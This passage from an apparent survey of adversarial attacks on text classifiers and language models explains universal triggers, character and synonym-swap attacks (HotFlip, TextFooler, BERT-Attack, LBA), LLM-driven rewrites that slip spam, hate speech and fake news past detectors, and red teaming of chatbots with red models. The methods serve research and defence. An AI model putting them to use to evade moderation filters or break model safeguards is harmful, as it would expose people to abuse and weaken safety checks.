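Here f is the target model, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and L is small when the model gives that label. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words that lower L.

For one sentiment classifier, the attack produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

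The trigger that Wallace and colleagues wrote is a new text, but each review with the trigger attached is a perturbation of the original review. By the formula given earlier, the drop to 29.1% corresponds to a success rate of about 66%, assuming that the trigger didn't correct any existing mistakes. This is the share of reviews on which one fixed phrase worked, whereas in the TextAttack run the program could devise a separate edit for every review. Anyone who has the phrase can use it without further access to the model.

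Adding the trigger must also not change the correct label of any text. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from the sentiment triggers because adding "amazing" to a negative review might make the review itself less negative.

Their attack on entailment models is more doubtful. It added one word to the front of the second sentence in each pair, and "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, explain that crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by negating the first sentence, so models learned to associate negative words with that label. They also note that research on triggers assumes that nonsense phrases leave the meaning unchanged. That assumption may not hold for a single ordinary word, such as "sad", which was another successful trigger.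 A photograph of a soccer game may show that men are playing a sport without showing that sad men are, and in that case the model would be right to stop answering "entailment".

Triggers also tend to be easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect phrases as odd as "zoning tapping fiennes", and looks for natural-sounding replacements.

#### A complete paraphrase

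A paraphrase can change every word and still be a perturbation, because it has to keep the original's meaning. Morris and colleagues count paraphrasing as an attack method meant to satisfy constraints on meaning, grammar and suspicion, but not on how many characters change. The size of the change therefore can't distinguish editing a text from writing a new one.

The connection between a rewording and the original text weakens as the rewording gets looser. "The story is boring and the humour doesn't work" is a paraphrase of the invented review. "I was bored and never laughed" leaves out the plot but keeps the gist. "A waste of an evening" keeps only the low opinion, and could equally be a rewording of a complaint about the acting. At that point the original contributes only its label. A study that accepts such rewordings is testing the model on new reviews, even if a program produced each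 one from an old review.

Accurate paraphrases are hard to produce automatically, so Jia and Liang avoided them. Li and colleagues say that few attacks use them.

#### An edit that changes the correct answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test examples just enough to change the correct answer, usually while keeping most of the wording. In one film review, a "promising" premise became "perfect", and a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience became one that "creates a deep connection". These edits changed the correct label from negative to positive. A contrast set is a group of such variants of one original example.

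Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An adversarial edit tries to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, whereas a contrast edit changes the correct answer, and the model fails if its own answer doesn't change to match. The text in a contrast set stays close to the original, but the original label no longer applies, so the experts had to supply a new one. Research on attacks usually treats closeness and label preservation together, but contrast sets show that an edited text can stay close to the original without keeping its label.

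The experts also edited without seeing a model's answers, because Gardner and colleagues feared that the examples would otherwise reflect that model's quirks. Their contrast sets are not attacks in the sense used here, because nobody designed the edits to make a model fail. The same edit would be an attack if someone made it after finding that a model overlooked it, but it would violate Morris and colleagues' usual constraints because it changes the text's meaning.

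Models did much worse on the contrast sets for ten datasets than on the original tests, with drops of up to 25%. The drop was even larger on "contrast consistency", which gives credit only if the model is right about every text in a set. This is partly because the scoring is stricter. A model that is right about 90% of texts would get every text in a set of five right only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can reveal a misunderstanding but can't rule one out, because experts can label only a few of the possible variants.

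Li and colleagues classify both contrast sets and Jia and Liang's distracting sentences as "debiased data". Both break shortcuts that a model could have learned from its training examples. But the two methods treat labels in opposite ways, because Jia and Liang took care to keep the correct answer the same.

#### A new text grown from an old one

*Q-FAKER* (2025) attacks detectors of spam, toxic comments, disinformation and sensitive information. It uses controlled text generation, in which a program writes text while another component steers it towards some property. The evaluation started from 1,000 texts from each of eight datasets and scored the results on similarity in meaning to the originals, fluency and the number of grammatical errors added.

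Whether such an output is an edit or a new text depends on how the similarity score is used. If a low score disqualifies an output, a successful output has to stay similar to its starting text, so it is a perturbation, or edited version, of that text. If the score only measures quality, an output can count as a success even if it says something quite different from its starting text.

Suppose a program is given an advertisement for cheap watches and produces one for cheap handbags. This breaks the content-preserving rule, so the output is no use to a spammer hired to sell watches. It does satisfy the content-constrained rule, which is enough for a spammer who only needs some advertisement to get through and uses the original just as a source of ideas.

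### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that an attack must be imperceptible, meaning that people can't easily notice it. Checking this with people is slow and expensive, so researchers use substitutes, such as a limit on the number of changed words or a minimum similarity in meaning to the original text.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "imperceptible". *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the text looks the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" is a visible change, but it is semantically imperceptible if it preserves the meaning. Few people on either side object to requiring that the meaning be preserved. The substantive disagreement is over whether it is acceptable for readers to notice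 that something is odd.

In Gilmer and colleagues' main example of an attack that people may notice, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to viewers who haven't paid. An automated system looks for copies of the broadcast and shuts them down. To try to evade it, the pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen. Like the readers of a pirated PDF, the viewers don't mind these changes as long as they can follow the fight.

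The viewers in this case are on the attacker's side. Gilmer and colleagues contrast them with people who see a compromising photograph that a harasser has slipped past a social network's filter. Those people are neutral, but the photograph is harmful even if they can tell that someone altered it.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make the same case for text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few resources as an attacker's primary goals, and small edits and good grammar as secondary. Their reason is that someone sending abuse past a filter wants the message to arrive and remain abusive. They also complain that research on attacks mostly tests sentiment and entailment models, which real attackers have little reason to fool.

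ROCKET is a deliberately crude attack method, designed to imitate real attackers, that garbles characters and adds irrelevant words. Its test targets were BERT-based classifiers that returned only a decision, without a confidence score. On a dataset of computer-generated product reviews, ROCKET succeeded 97.2% of the time and needed about 37 queries per attack. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, succeeded 18.2% of the time and needed about 360 queries.

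Human judges also rated how well the attacks on two tasks preserved the harmful meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. On toxic comments, ROCKET scored 1.98. BERT-Attack, a more sophisticated method that uses a language model to choose replacement words, scored only 0.35 because it had often destroyed the harmful meaning.

These results support the claim that visible edits can serve an attacker better than subtle ones, but not on every dataset. ROCKET succeeded on only 6.5% of messages in one spam collection and 1.1% in another. Some of its successes would also be hard to use. For toxic comments, Chen and colleagues set it to add 180 copies of a friendly word, although the posts in one dataset, taken from Twitter, averaged about 14 words. The added words alone exceed 1,000 characters, and Twitter then allowed only 280 in an ordinary post.

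A language model nevertheless scored these padded posts as more fluent than the originals. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the model was trained on a lot of informal writing. The repetition may be a simpler explanation, since predictable text gets better scores and the fiftieth copy of a word is easy to predict. Either way, the score was a poor guide to what a reader would find natural.

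*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) argues that where people read the text, an effective attack must be natural, meaning that readers believe a person wrote it. Fake news and phishing emails, for example, have to get past a detector and then persuade a person. An edited news story that refers to "Donald Hobo" may pass the detector but will convince nobody. In the paper's survey of 378 people, participants judged 60.3% of the edited texts they saw to be computer-altered.

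Chen and colleagues concede much of this. They say that fluent spam and fake news will get a better response, and that they are only lowering the priority of fluency when it conflicts with the attacker's main goals. The two papers mostly deal with text meant for different readers. The target of an insult will understand it however strangely it is spelled, while a phishing email fails if its reader becomes suspicious.

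Even in the phishing case, the change doesn't have to be unnoticeable. The victim has no earlier version of the email to compare it with, so it only has to look genuine. Gilmer and colleagues would call such an email a non-suspicious input, and the attacker could just as well write it from scratch. Indistinguishability would matter to a reader who has both texts, such as a lawyer comparing two drafts of a contract. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it makes an attack easier to deny and may let it work for longer. But they argue that an attacker who can't make a subtle change will usually try an obvious one.

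Researchers also keep edits small for reasons unrelated to what attackers want. As already described, they need to be certain that the original label still applies. Chen and colleagues add that small edits are important when developers use adversarial examples as training data, where quality matters more than realism. Researchers who limit edits for these reasons don't need to claim that a real attacker would do the same.

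## How programs edit text to mislead a model

In the TextAttack library, Morris and colleagues build every editing attack from four parts, a scheme that *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* also adopts. The first two are the goal function and the constraints described earlier. The third, the transformation, is the set of edits the program may make, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The fourth, the search method, determines which of those edits to try and in what order.

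A program needs a search method because it can't try everything. If a text has W words and each word has k possible substitutes, there are (k + 1)^W − 1 edited versions, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out. For a 20-word review with ten substitutes per word, that is about 7 × 10^20. The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of edited texts that the attack would accept:

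S(x) = {x′ : the permitted edits can turn x into x′, and every C_j(x, x′) is true}

The program searches S(x) for a text x′ that meets the goal. When the goal is a wrong label, most searches measure progress by 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y(x′) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label y.

The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2020 and mostly targeted classifiers built on LSTMs or BERT. Those models are now well behind the state of the art, but newer attacks still reuse parts of these methods.

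### Changing characters

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time and sorts them by topic. One story described the mood in Soweto on the township's centenary. The classifier labelled it "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label to "Science/Technology", with 95% confidence.

HotFlip is a white-box attack. The classifier receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from a's position to b's. The gradient shows how fast the model's error, J, would rise if the number in each position rose, so the estimated effect of the swap is

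∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P". Replacing "d" with "P" should then raise the model's error by about 1.3. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every possible swap in the text. Testing each swap separately would take 13,800 queries for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

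The estimate is rough because it assumes that the error rises in a straight line from "d" to "P". HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each edit. It combines edits using a beam search that keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts, extends each by one more edit, and again keeps the best ten. The program could change up to 10% of the characters. It misled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label.

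Ebrahimi and colleagues examined how the classifier represents words to see why single characters mattered so much. The classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters, and one edit can change that representation greatly. After "past" became "pas!t", the words with the most similar representations were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task".

HotFlip can also swap whole words, but these swaps are more likely to change the meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to be similar to the old one and the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words. Under these limits, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

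DeepWordBug, the character attack in the TextAttack run described earlier, works without gradients. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder, records how much the model's confidence changes, and misspells the words that matter most. Researchers have since also used gradient search on chat assistants, to look for text that gets past a model's safeguards.

### Ranking words and replacing them

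*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduces TextFooler, which applies the same idea to synonyms. It needs access to the model's confidence scores but not its internals, and it works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in confidence in the new label. Rank the words by this score and discard function words.
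2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 synonyms. These come from a set of word vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. Discard any synonym that is a different part of speech, or that makes the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original according to a program that compares sentences.
4. Try the remaining synonyms on the model. If any of them changes the label, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

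Suppose a classifier labels the review "A warm film with a clever script" positive with 94% confidence. The scores in this example are invented.

| Text given to the classifier | Confidence in "positive" | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| A warm film with a ___ script | 62% | Ranks "clever" first (a fall of 32 points) |
| A ___ film with a clever script | 71% | Ranks "warm" second (23 points) |
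| A warm film with a clever ___ | 90% | Ranks "script" third (4 points) |
| A warm ___ with a clever script | 93% | Ranks "film" fourth (1 point) |
| A warm film with a smart script | 91% | Rejects "smart" |
| A warm film with an ingenious script | 88% | Rejects "ingenious" |
| A warm film with a cunning script | 57% | Keeps "cunning" |
| A heated film with a cunning script | 58% | Rejects "heated" |
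| A toasty film with a cunning script | 31% | Label changes, but the sentence is less similar |
| A cosy film with a cunning script | 44% | Label changes; returns this text |

The program never tries "cleverly", because it is the wrong part of speech, or "tepid", because it fails the sentence check. It queries the model 14 times: once for the original, seven times for the deletions (including the three function words, which the table omits) and six times for the synonyms.

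This kind of search is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never revises an earlier choice. Suppose "A toasty film with a clever script" would have scored 48%. Replacing only "warm" would then have been enough to mislead the model, but the program had already replaced "clever" with "cunning" before it tried alternatives to "warm".

TextFooler was still very effective. On film reviews that averaged 20 words, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about a sixth of the words, using 166 queries per review. Most of the drop depended on how it ranked the words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

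The attack could easily get a classifier to label real news as fake, but the reverse was much harder. Many of its edits also worked only on the model they were made for. On a set of longer film reviews, BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the texts that had fooled an LSTM.

### Genetic search

A search can avoid committing early to particular edits by developing many edited texts at once. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) does this with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection.

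One program starts by making 60 copies of the original text and changing one word in each. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many synonyms. It then finds up to eight close synonyms, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and chooses the one that most raises the target model's confidence in the wrong label.

If none of the 60 texts has changed the label, the program breeds a new generation. It keeps the best text unchanged. To fill each of the other 59 places, it draws two parents at random, favoring better texts, and makes a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then makes one more synonym swap in the child. In the invented example, "A toasty film with a clever script" and "A warm film with a cunning script" could produce "A toasty film with a cunning script", which combines both swaps. If no text has changed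 the label after 20 generations, the program stops.

Alzantot and colleagues allowed their program to change at most 20% of the words in a film review and 25% of those in the second sentence of an entailment pair. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and 70% of the entailment pairs. A simpler program that made the same kind of swap without breeding succeeded on 52% of the reviews. The second sentences averaged nine words, so the program could usually change only two. One change was sometimes enough. Replacing "runner" with "racer", for example, changed the model's label from entailment to contradiction.

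### Letting a language model choose the words

Synonym lists don't take context into account. In one edit, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other", because the two words are near-synonyms in another sense of "show". In 2020, two groups instead used BERT to suggest replacements. BERT was trained to fill in blanks in text, so the words it suggests usually fit the sentence.

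*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then blanks out an important word and takes BERT's 50 most likely words to fill the blank. It can also add a word by inserting a blank beside the important one and filling that. The weakness is that a word can fit the sentence but reverse its meaning. For example, BERT may well propose "bad" for the last word of "the food was good". Garg and Ramakrishnan try to catch such cases by checking how similar the new sentence is to the original.

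Replacement alone was weaker than TextFooler against BERT classifiers on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's suggestions disturb a BERT classifier less because the attacker and the target derive from the same model. Replacing a word and then inserting another beside it was stronger than TextFooler on all seven. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95% to 12%, while TextFooler reduced it to 27%.

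BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) blanks out words only to rank them. To find replacements, it gives BERT the whole sentence. If "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but when "cat" is left in, BERT's predictions tend to stay closer to it. A single run of BERT also supplies candidates for every word in the text. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the program uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers.

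On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, using 273 queries per review. TextFooler reduced it to 6.6%, changing 12.8% of the words and using 743 queries. But when the attacks edited the second sentence of Bowman and colleagues' entailment pairs, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack.

### Rewording whole sentences

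Word swaps don't change a sentence's structure. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a program to change the structure while keeping the meaning (*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, 2018).

Training the paraphrasing program required millions of paraphrases, which came from back-translation. A translation program translated a large collection of Czech texts that already had English translations, producing pairs of English sentences with roughly the same meaning. A parser then labelled the grammatical structure of the sentences in each pair, and the paraphrasing program learned to turn one sentence into the other when given the other's structure.

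An attacker supplies a sentence and a template that gives only the top levels of the desired structure, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One program expands the template into a full grammatical structure, and another rewrites the sentence to fit that structure. One template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". A template that doesn't suit the sentence can produce nonsense, so Iyyer and colleagues discarded outputs that shared too few words with the original or scored too low on similarity to it.

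The attack paraphrased each sentence using ten templates. It succeeded on a sentence if the model was right about the original but wrong about at least one paraphrase. This was hardly a search, since the model's answers did not affect what the attack tried next. It still succeeded on many more examples than ordinary back-translation, which mostly changes individual words.

Jin and colleagues describe a related method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), which turns machine-made paraphrases into general rewriting rules. One such rule might contract "what is" to "what's" wherever it appears. Once someone finds a rule that often changes a model's answer, they can apply it to a new text without searching for edits.

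### Separating the search from the constraints

The attacks differ in several parts at once, as this comparison shows.

| Attack | Permitted edits | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Character substitutions, insertions and deletions | At most 10% of characters; no edit may create another known word | Beam search using gradients |
| TextFooler | Synonyms from word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, in order of importance |
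| Genetic attack | Synonyms from word vectors | Word similarity, fit with nearby words, at most 20–25% of words | Genetic |
| BAE | BERT's fillers for a blank, including inserted words | Sentence similarity; part of speech for replacements | Greedy, in order of importance |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions with the word in view | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Greedy, in order of importance |
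| Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases | New sentence structures | Shared words, sentence similarity | Ten templates |

This makes published success rates hard to compare. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% of entailment pairs, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack. TextFooler might have searched better, or its constraints might have allowed more edits. Looser constraints enlarge S(x), which is then likely to contain more texts that fool the model, so the success rate can rise without a better search.

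In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches on the same 1,000 film reviews against the same BERT classifier. They first used TextFooler's constraints, then a much stricter set that required closer synonyms and more similar sentences and added a grammar checker.

| Constraints | Greedy search: success | Greedy search: queries | Genetic search: success | Genetic search: queries |
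|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than that of TextFooler's search under the looser constraints and 1.4 points higher under the stricter ones, where it used about 160 times as many queries. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, so TextFooler's higher published rate came from its looser constraints.

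An experimenter who changes the search and the constraints together could mistake a large effect of the constraints for an improvement in the search. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a sampling method whose inventors reported that it beat the genetic attack, although they had dropped that attack's constraints on meaning.

Yoo and colleagues also tested other searches, each with three combinations of synonyms and constraints. Beam search with a width of eight did at least as well as the genetic search in 14 of 15 comparisons, and used fewer queries in 11. So the genetic search's small lead over TextFooler's search doesn't show that breeding is the best way to look further ahead. Particle swarm optimisation, another population-based method, beat beam search by about 1% on average but needed around six times as many queries.

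The best search method depends on the length of the text. Beam search considers every word again after each edit, so the number of queries it needs grows with the square of the length. For ranked greedy search, the number grows in proportion to the length. In one set of attacks on Yelp reviews, beam search succeeded 95.6% of the time with 19,810 queries per success, and ranked greedy search succeeded 91.9% of the time with 364. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything much longer, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

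### Attacks that see only the label

TextFooler's ranking depends on small changes in confidence, but many real services return only a label. An attacker would learn nothing from deleting "clever" from the invented review, because the label would still be "positive". Attacks on these services usually start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then make the clumsy edit better while keeping the label wrong.

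LBA, by Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, is a recent version designed for attackers who can make few queries. After the random start, it repeatedly picks one of the changed words and proposes a different synonym. It scores the resulting text x′ by

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

Q measures how fluent the text is and how close it is to the original x, and the program can calculate it without querying the target. A estimates how much the changed position matters, based on how often changes there have coincided with a wrong label so far. The program compares the candidate's score with the current text's and decides partly at random whether to accept the candidate, so it sometimes accepts a worse-scoring text and can undo earlier choices. It queries the target only with candidates it accepts.

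LBA succeeded on 90.7% of short reviews of films against a BERT classifier with 50 queries per review, and on 94.6% with 150. TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% and 73.2%, even though it could see the classifier's confidence scores. With 50 queries per review, LBA succeeded on 89.6% of the film reviews against Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and on 71.7% against a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the longer Yelp reviews, with 200 queries each, its success rates were 63.1% against Llama 2 and 50.7% against GPT-4o.

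We can learn little about LBA's own search from these rates. Guo and colleagues gave the same random start to four rival label-only attacks, and all four have the same success rate as LBA, because an attack has already succeeded by the time its search begins. LBA improves the quality of the edited text. The gap between LBA and TextFooler is also hard to interpret. TextFooler uses about 20 of its 50 queries to rank the words of a typical review, but it also has stricter constraints. It checks sentence similarity at every step, while the random start requires only synonyms of the right part of speech. Some of the gap may therefore come from looser constraints, as it did in the comparison between TextFooler and the genetic attack.

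### Language models that rewrite text

A large language model can carry out most of an editing attack. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used language models to rewrite spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news so that another language model would classify them as harmless. The attacker sees only the label that the target model assigns.

In DyDec, one model explains why the target probably gave the label it did, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the rewrite fails, the models receive feedback and try again, for up to eight rounds. A cheaper method, StaDec, gives the rewriting model fixed instructions and leaves it to work out the rest. On GPT-4o, DyDec costs about 7 cents per text and StaDec about 1.5 cents.

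The table gives success rates. In the first four columns of results, the same model served as both attacker and target.

| Task | Llama 3 70B, DyDec | Llama 3 70B, StaDec | GPT-4o, DyDec | GPT-4o, StaDec | GPT-4o attacking Llama 3, DyDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 63.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 25.3% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.4% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 98.9% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 92.0% | 93.1% |
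| Toxic comments | 86.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| Fake news | 100% | 100% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 60.9% |

In the first four columns, the attacks succeed less often against GPT-4o than against Llama 3, at least partly because the attacker and the similarity constraint also differed. Each model rewrote the texts and judged their similarity itself, and the similarity threshold was higher for GPT-4o. In the last column, GPT-4o rewrites and judges the texts used to attack Llama 3, and the success rate on fake news falls from 100% to 60.9%. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama 3 had given high similarity scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

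They also tested an earlier method that asks a language model for typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases without telling it what the edits should achieve. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any task, and they conclude that minor edits no longer mislead modern models. LBA's results suggest a narrower conclusion, because it misled GPT-4o on most film reviews by swapping synonyms. Film reviews may be easier to attack than spam or hate speech, but LBA also kept swapping words until the target's label changed, while the earlier method did not.

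## How programs write attack inputs from scratch

The attacks in the previous section all start from an existing text, and most assume its correct label is known. A program that starts without a text has to write a complete input, run the target model on it and score the result. It then keeps the input, discards it or uses the score to write a better one. This loop can go wrong if the program writes an input that the model in fact handles correctly, or if it keeps exploiting one weakness.

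### A generator that supplies the label

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers this way in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They count any realistic picture as an "unrestricted" adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently than people do. This is the error-region test described earlier, applied without an original picture.

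To get pictures with known labels, they trained a generator g on labelled examples. It takes a list of random numbers z and a label y, and draws a picture of that class. Given the label "3", it draws a 3, and changing z changes how the 3 looks. The attack keeps y fixed and searches for a z that minimises

−log f(y_target | x) + λ₁ D(z, z⁰) − λ₂ log c(y | x), where x = g(z, y)

The first term is small when the target model is confident in the wrong label, y_target. The second term, D, penalises z for moving far from a random starting point z⁰, so that different starts lead to different pictures. The last term uses a second classifier, c, to check that the picture still belongs to class y. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms.

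The generator can still produce a poor image of a 3, so Song and colleagues had five crowdworkers label each picture and took the majority answer. Workers could also say that a picture belonged to no class. In a trial on ordinary handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Two of the target models had a mathematical guarantee against small edits. Attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could succeed on at most 5.8% of digits for the stronger model and 35% for the other. The new pictures had success rates of 88.8% and 86.6%, respectively. Every picture counted had already fooled the classifier, so these rates are the share of pictures that people gave the intended label. For the digit 1, the rates were only 57.3% and 48.3%.

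Song and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds, because it covers only small edits. Their attack also succeeded 84% to 91% of the time against three classifiers trained on small adversarial edits. Editing attacks had succeeded 10% to 60% of the time against the same classifiers, but the rates are not directly comparable because those attacks were untargeted and Song and colleagues' attack was targeted.

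An editing attack could nearly match the 86.6% by making larger changes, but those changes were easy to see. When people saw an altered digit beside an ordinary one, they picked out the altered one 92.9% of the time. They picked out the newly generated digits 76.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why labels are harder to guarantee in text

Song and colleagues chose images of digits and faces partly because crowdworkers can easily label them. Text is less convenient because a program searching for a model's errors tends to find single words that reverse the correct label.

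Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) built a generator that writes film reviews from random numbers and a chosen sentiment (*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*). They trained it with white-box access to a sentiment classifier, rewarding it when the classifier's label differed from the chosen sentiment. The easiest way to get a supposedly positive review labelled negative is to include words such as "bad", but then the review is no longer positive, so the classifier's label is correct.

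To prevent this, Ren and colleagues added a discriminator for each sentiment, a program that learns to tell generated reviews from real ones with that sentiment. The generator had to fool the discriminators as well as the classifier. On short reviews, the attack succeeded more often without discriminators (94.1%) than with them (90.2%). But when the researchers read samples of 100 reviews, they judged only 15% valid without discriminators, compared with 75% with them.

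In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. They gave it a list of one kind of statement about a group, and it wrote more of the same kind. Each new statement's intended label came from the list. To make the statements harder to classify, their program ALICE scored each possible next word by how natural it was and how far it pushed a toxicity classifier towards the wrong label, weighting the two equally.

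ALICE raised the share of statements that fooled the classifier from 16.8% to 26.4%. But the share of supposedly toxic statements that human annotators agreed were toxic fell from 67.7% to 40.3%. This is probably because the classifier is often right, so making a statement less hateful is one way to get the classifier to label it harmless. Statements meant to be harmless mostly stayed harmless, at 95.2% without ALICE and 92.1% with it.

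### Language models that question other language models

When the target is a chat assistant, the program can judge the reply instead of labelling the input, because a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the question was. Researchers usually call this kind of search red teaming. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that red teaming usually involves writing new inputs, while adversarial attacks usually involve editing existing ones, but that the two can share techniques.

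Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a language model, the red model, to write questions for a chatbot. Both were based on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. A classifier r(x, y) estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply y to question x was offensive. The questions had to be in ordinary language, so that any failures would resemble those users might run into. Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing the questions.

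1. In zero-shot sampling, the red model receives a one-sentence instruction to write questions and no examples. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies.
2. In few-shot sampling, the instruction also includes five of the earlier questions. The program picks each one with probability proportional to e^(r/T), with T set to 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 is therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one that scored 0.1.
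3. In supervised training, the red model trains on the zero-shot questions that drew offensive replies. It sees each one only once, which helps to keep its own questions varied.
4. In reinforcement learning, the red model writes a question, receives a reward that depends on the chatbot's reply, and becomes more likely to write questions that earn high rewards.

The reward was −log(1 − r(x, y)), which is about 0.7 when the classifier gives a 50% chance that the reply is offensive and 4.6 when it gives 99%. Text without a question mark earned −3. Training on this reward alone could make the red model settle on a single question, so Perez and colleagues added a penalty:

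loss = (1 − α) × L_reward + α × KL

L_reward falls as the expected reward rises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the red model's next-word probabilities have moved from their values at the start of reinforcement learning. The red model started as the model from the third method, which wrote fluent questions, so the KL penalty also discourages gibberish. A larger α keeps the red model closer to that starting model.

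### Success and variety

With α at 0.3, reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as a set written by paid human attackers. Few-shot sampling succeeded more often than zero-shot sampling, and its questions were only slightly less varied. Supervised training succeeded about as often as few-shot sampling but produced less varied questions.

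The reward makes this narrowing likely because it measures only average success, not the variety of failures found. Suppose one red model has a single question that works 90% of the time, and another has 50 different questions that each work 40% of the time. The first model earns more reward, but a developer would learn far more from the second.

Varied questions can also reveal failures they weren't written to find. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to their 500,000 zero-shot questions for runs of 13 words copied from the chatbot's training data, and found them in 1,709 replies. This check needed only a text comparison, not a classifier.

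In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured how the variety of a red model's attacks changed during training. The red model was trained only to succeed, while its target was trained to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava calculated the average difference in meaning between attacks with the same goal, and divided it by the figure for the untrained red model. After 24 updates, this ratio was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while first-try success against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. The ratio did not fall steadily, and in two runs it first rose, reaching 1.41 and 1.66.

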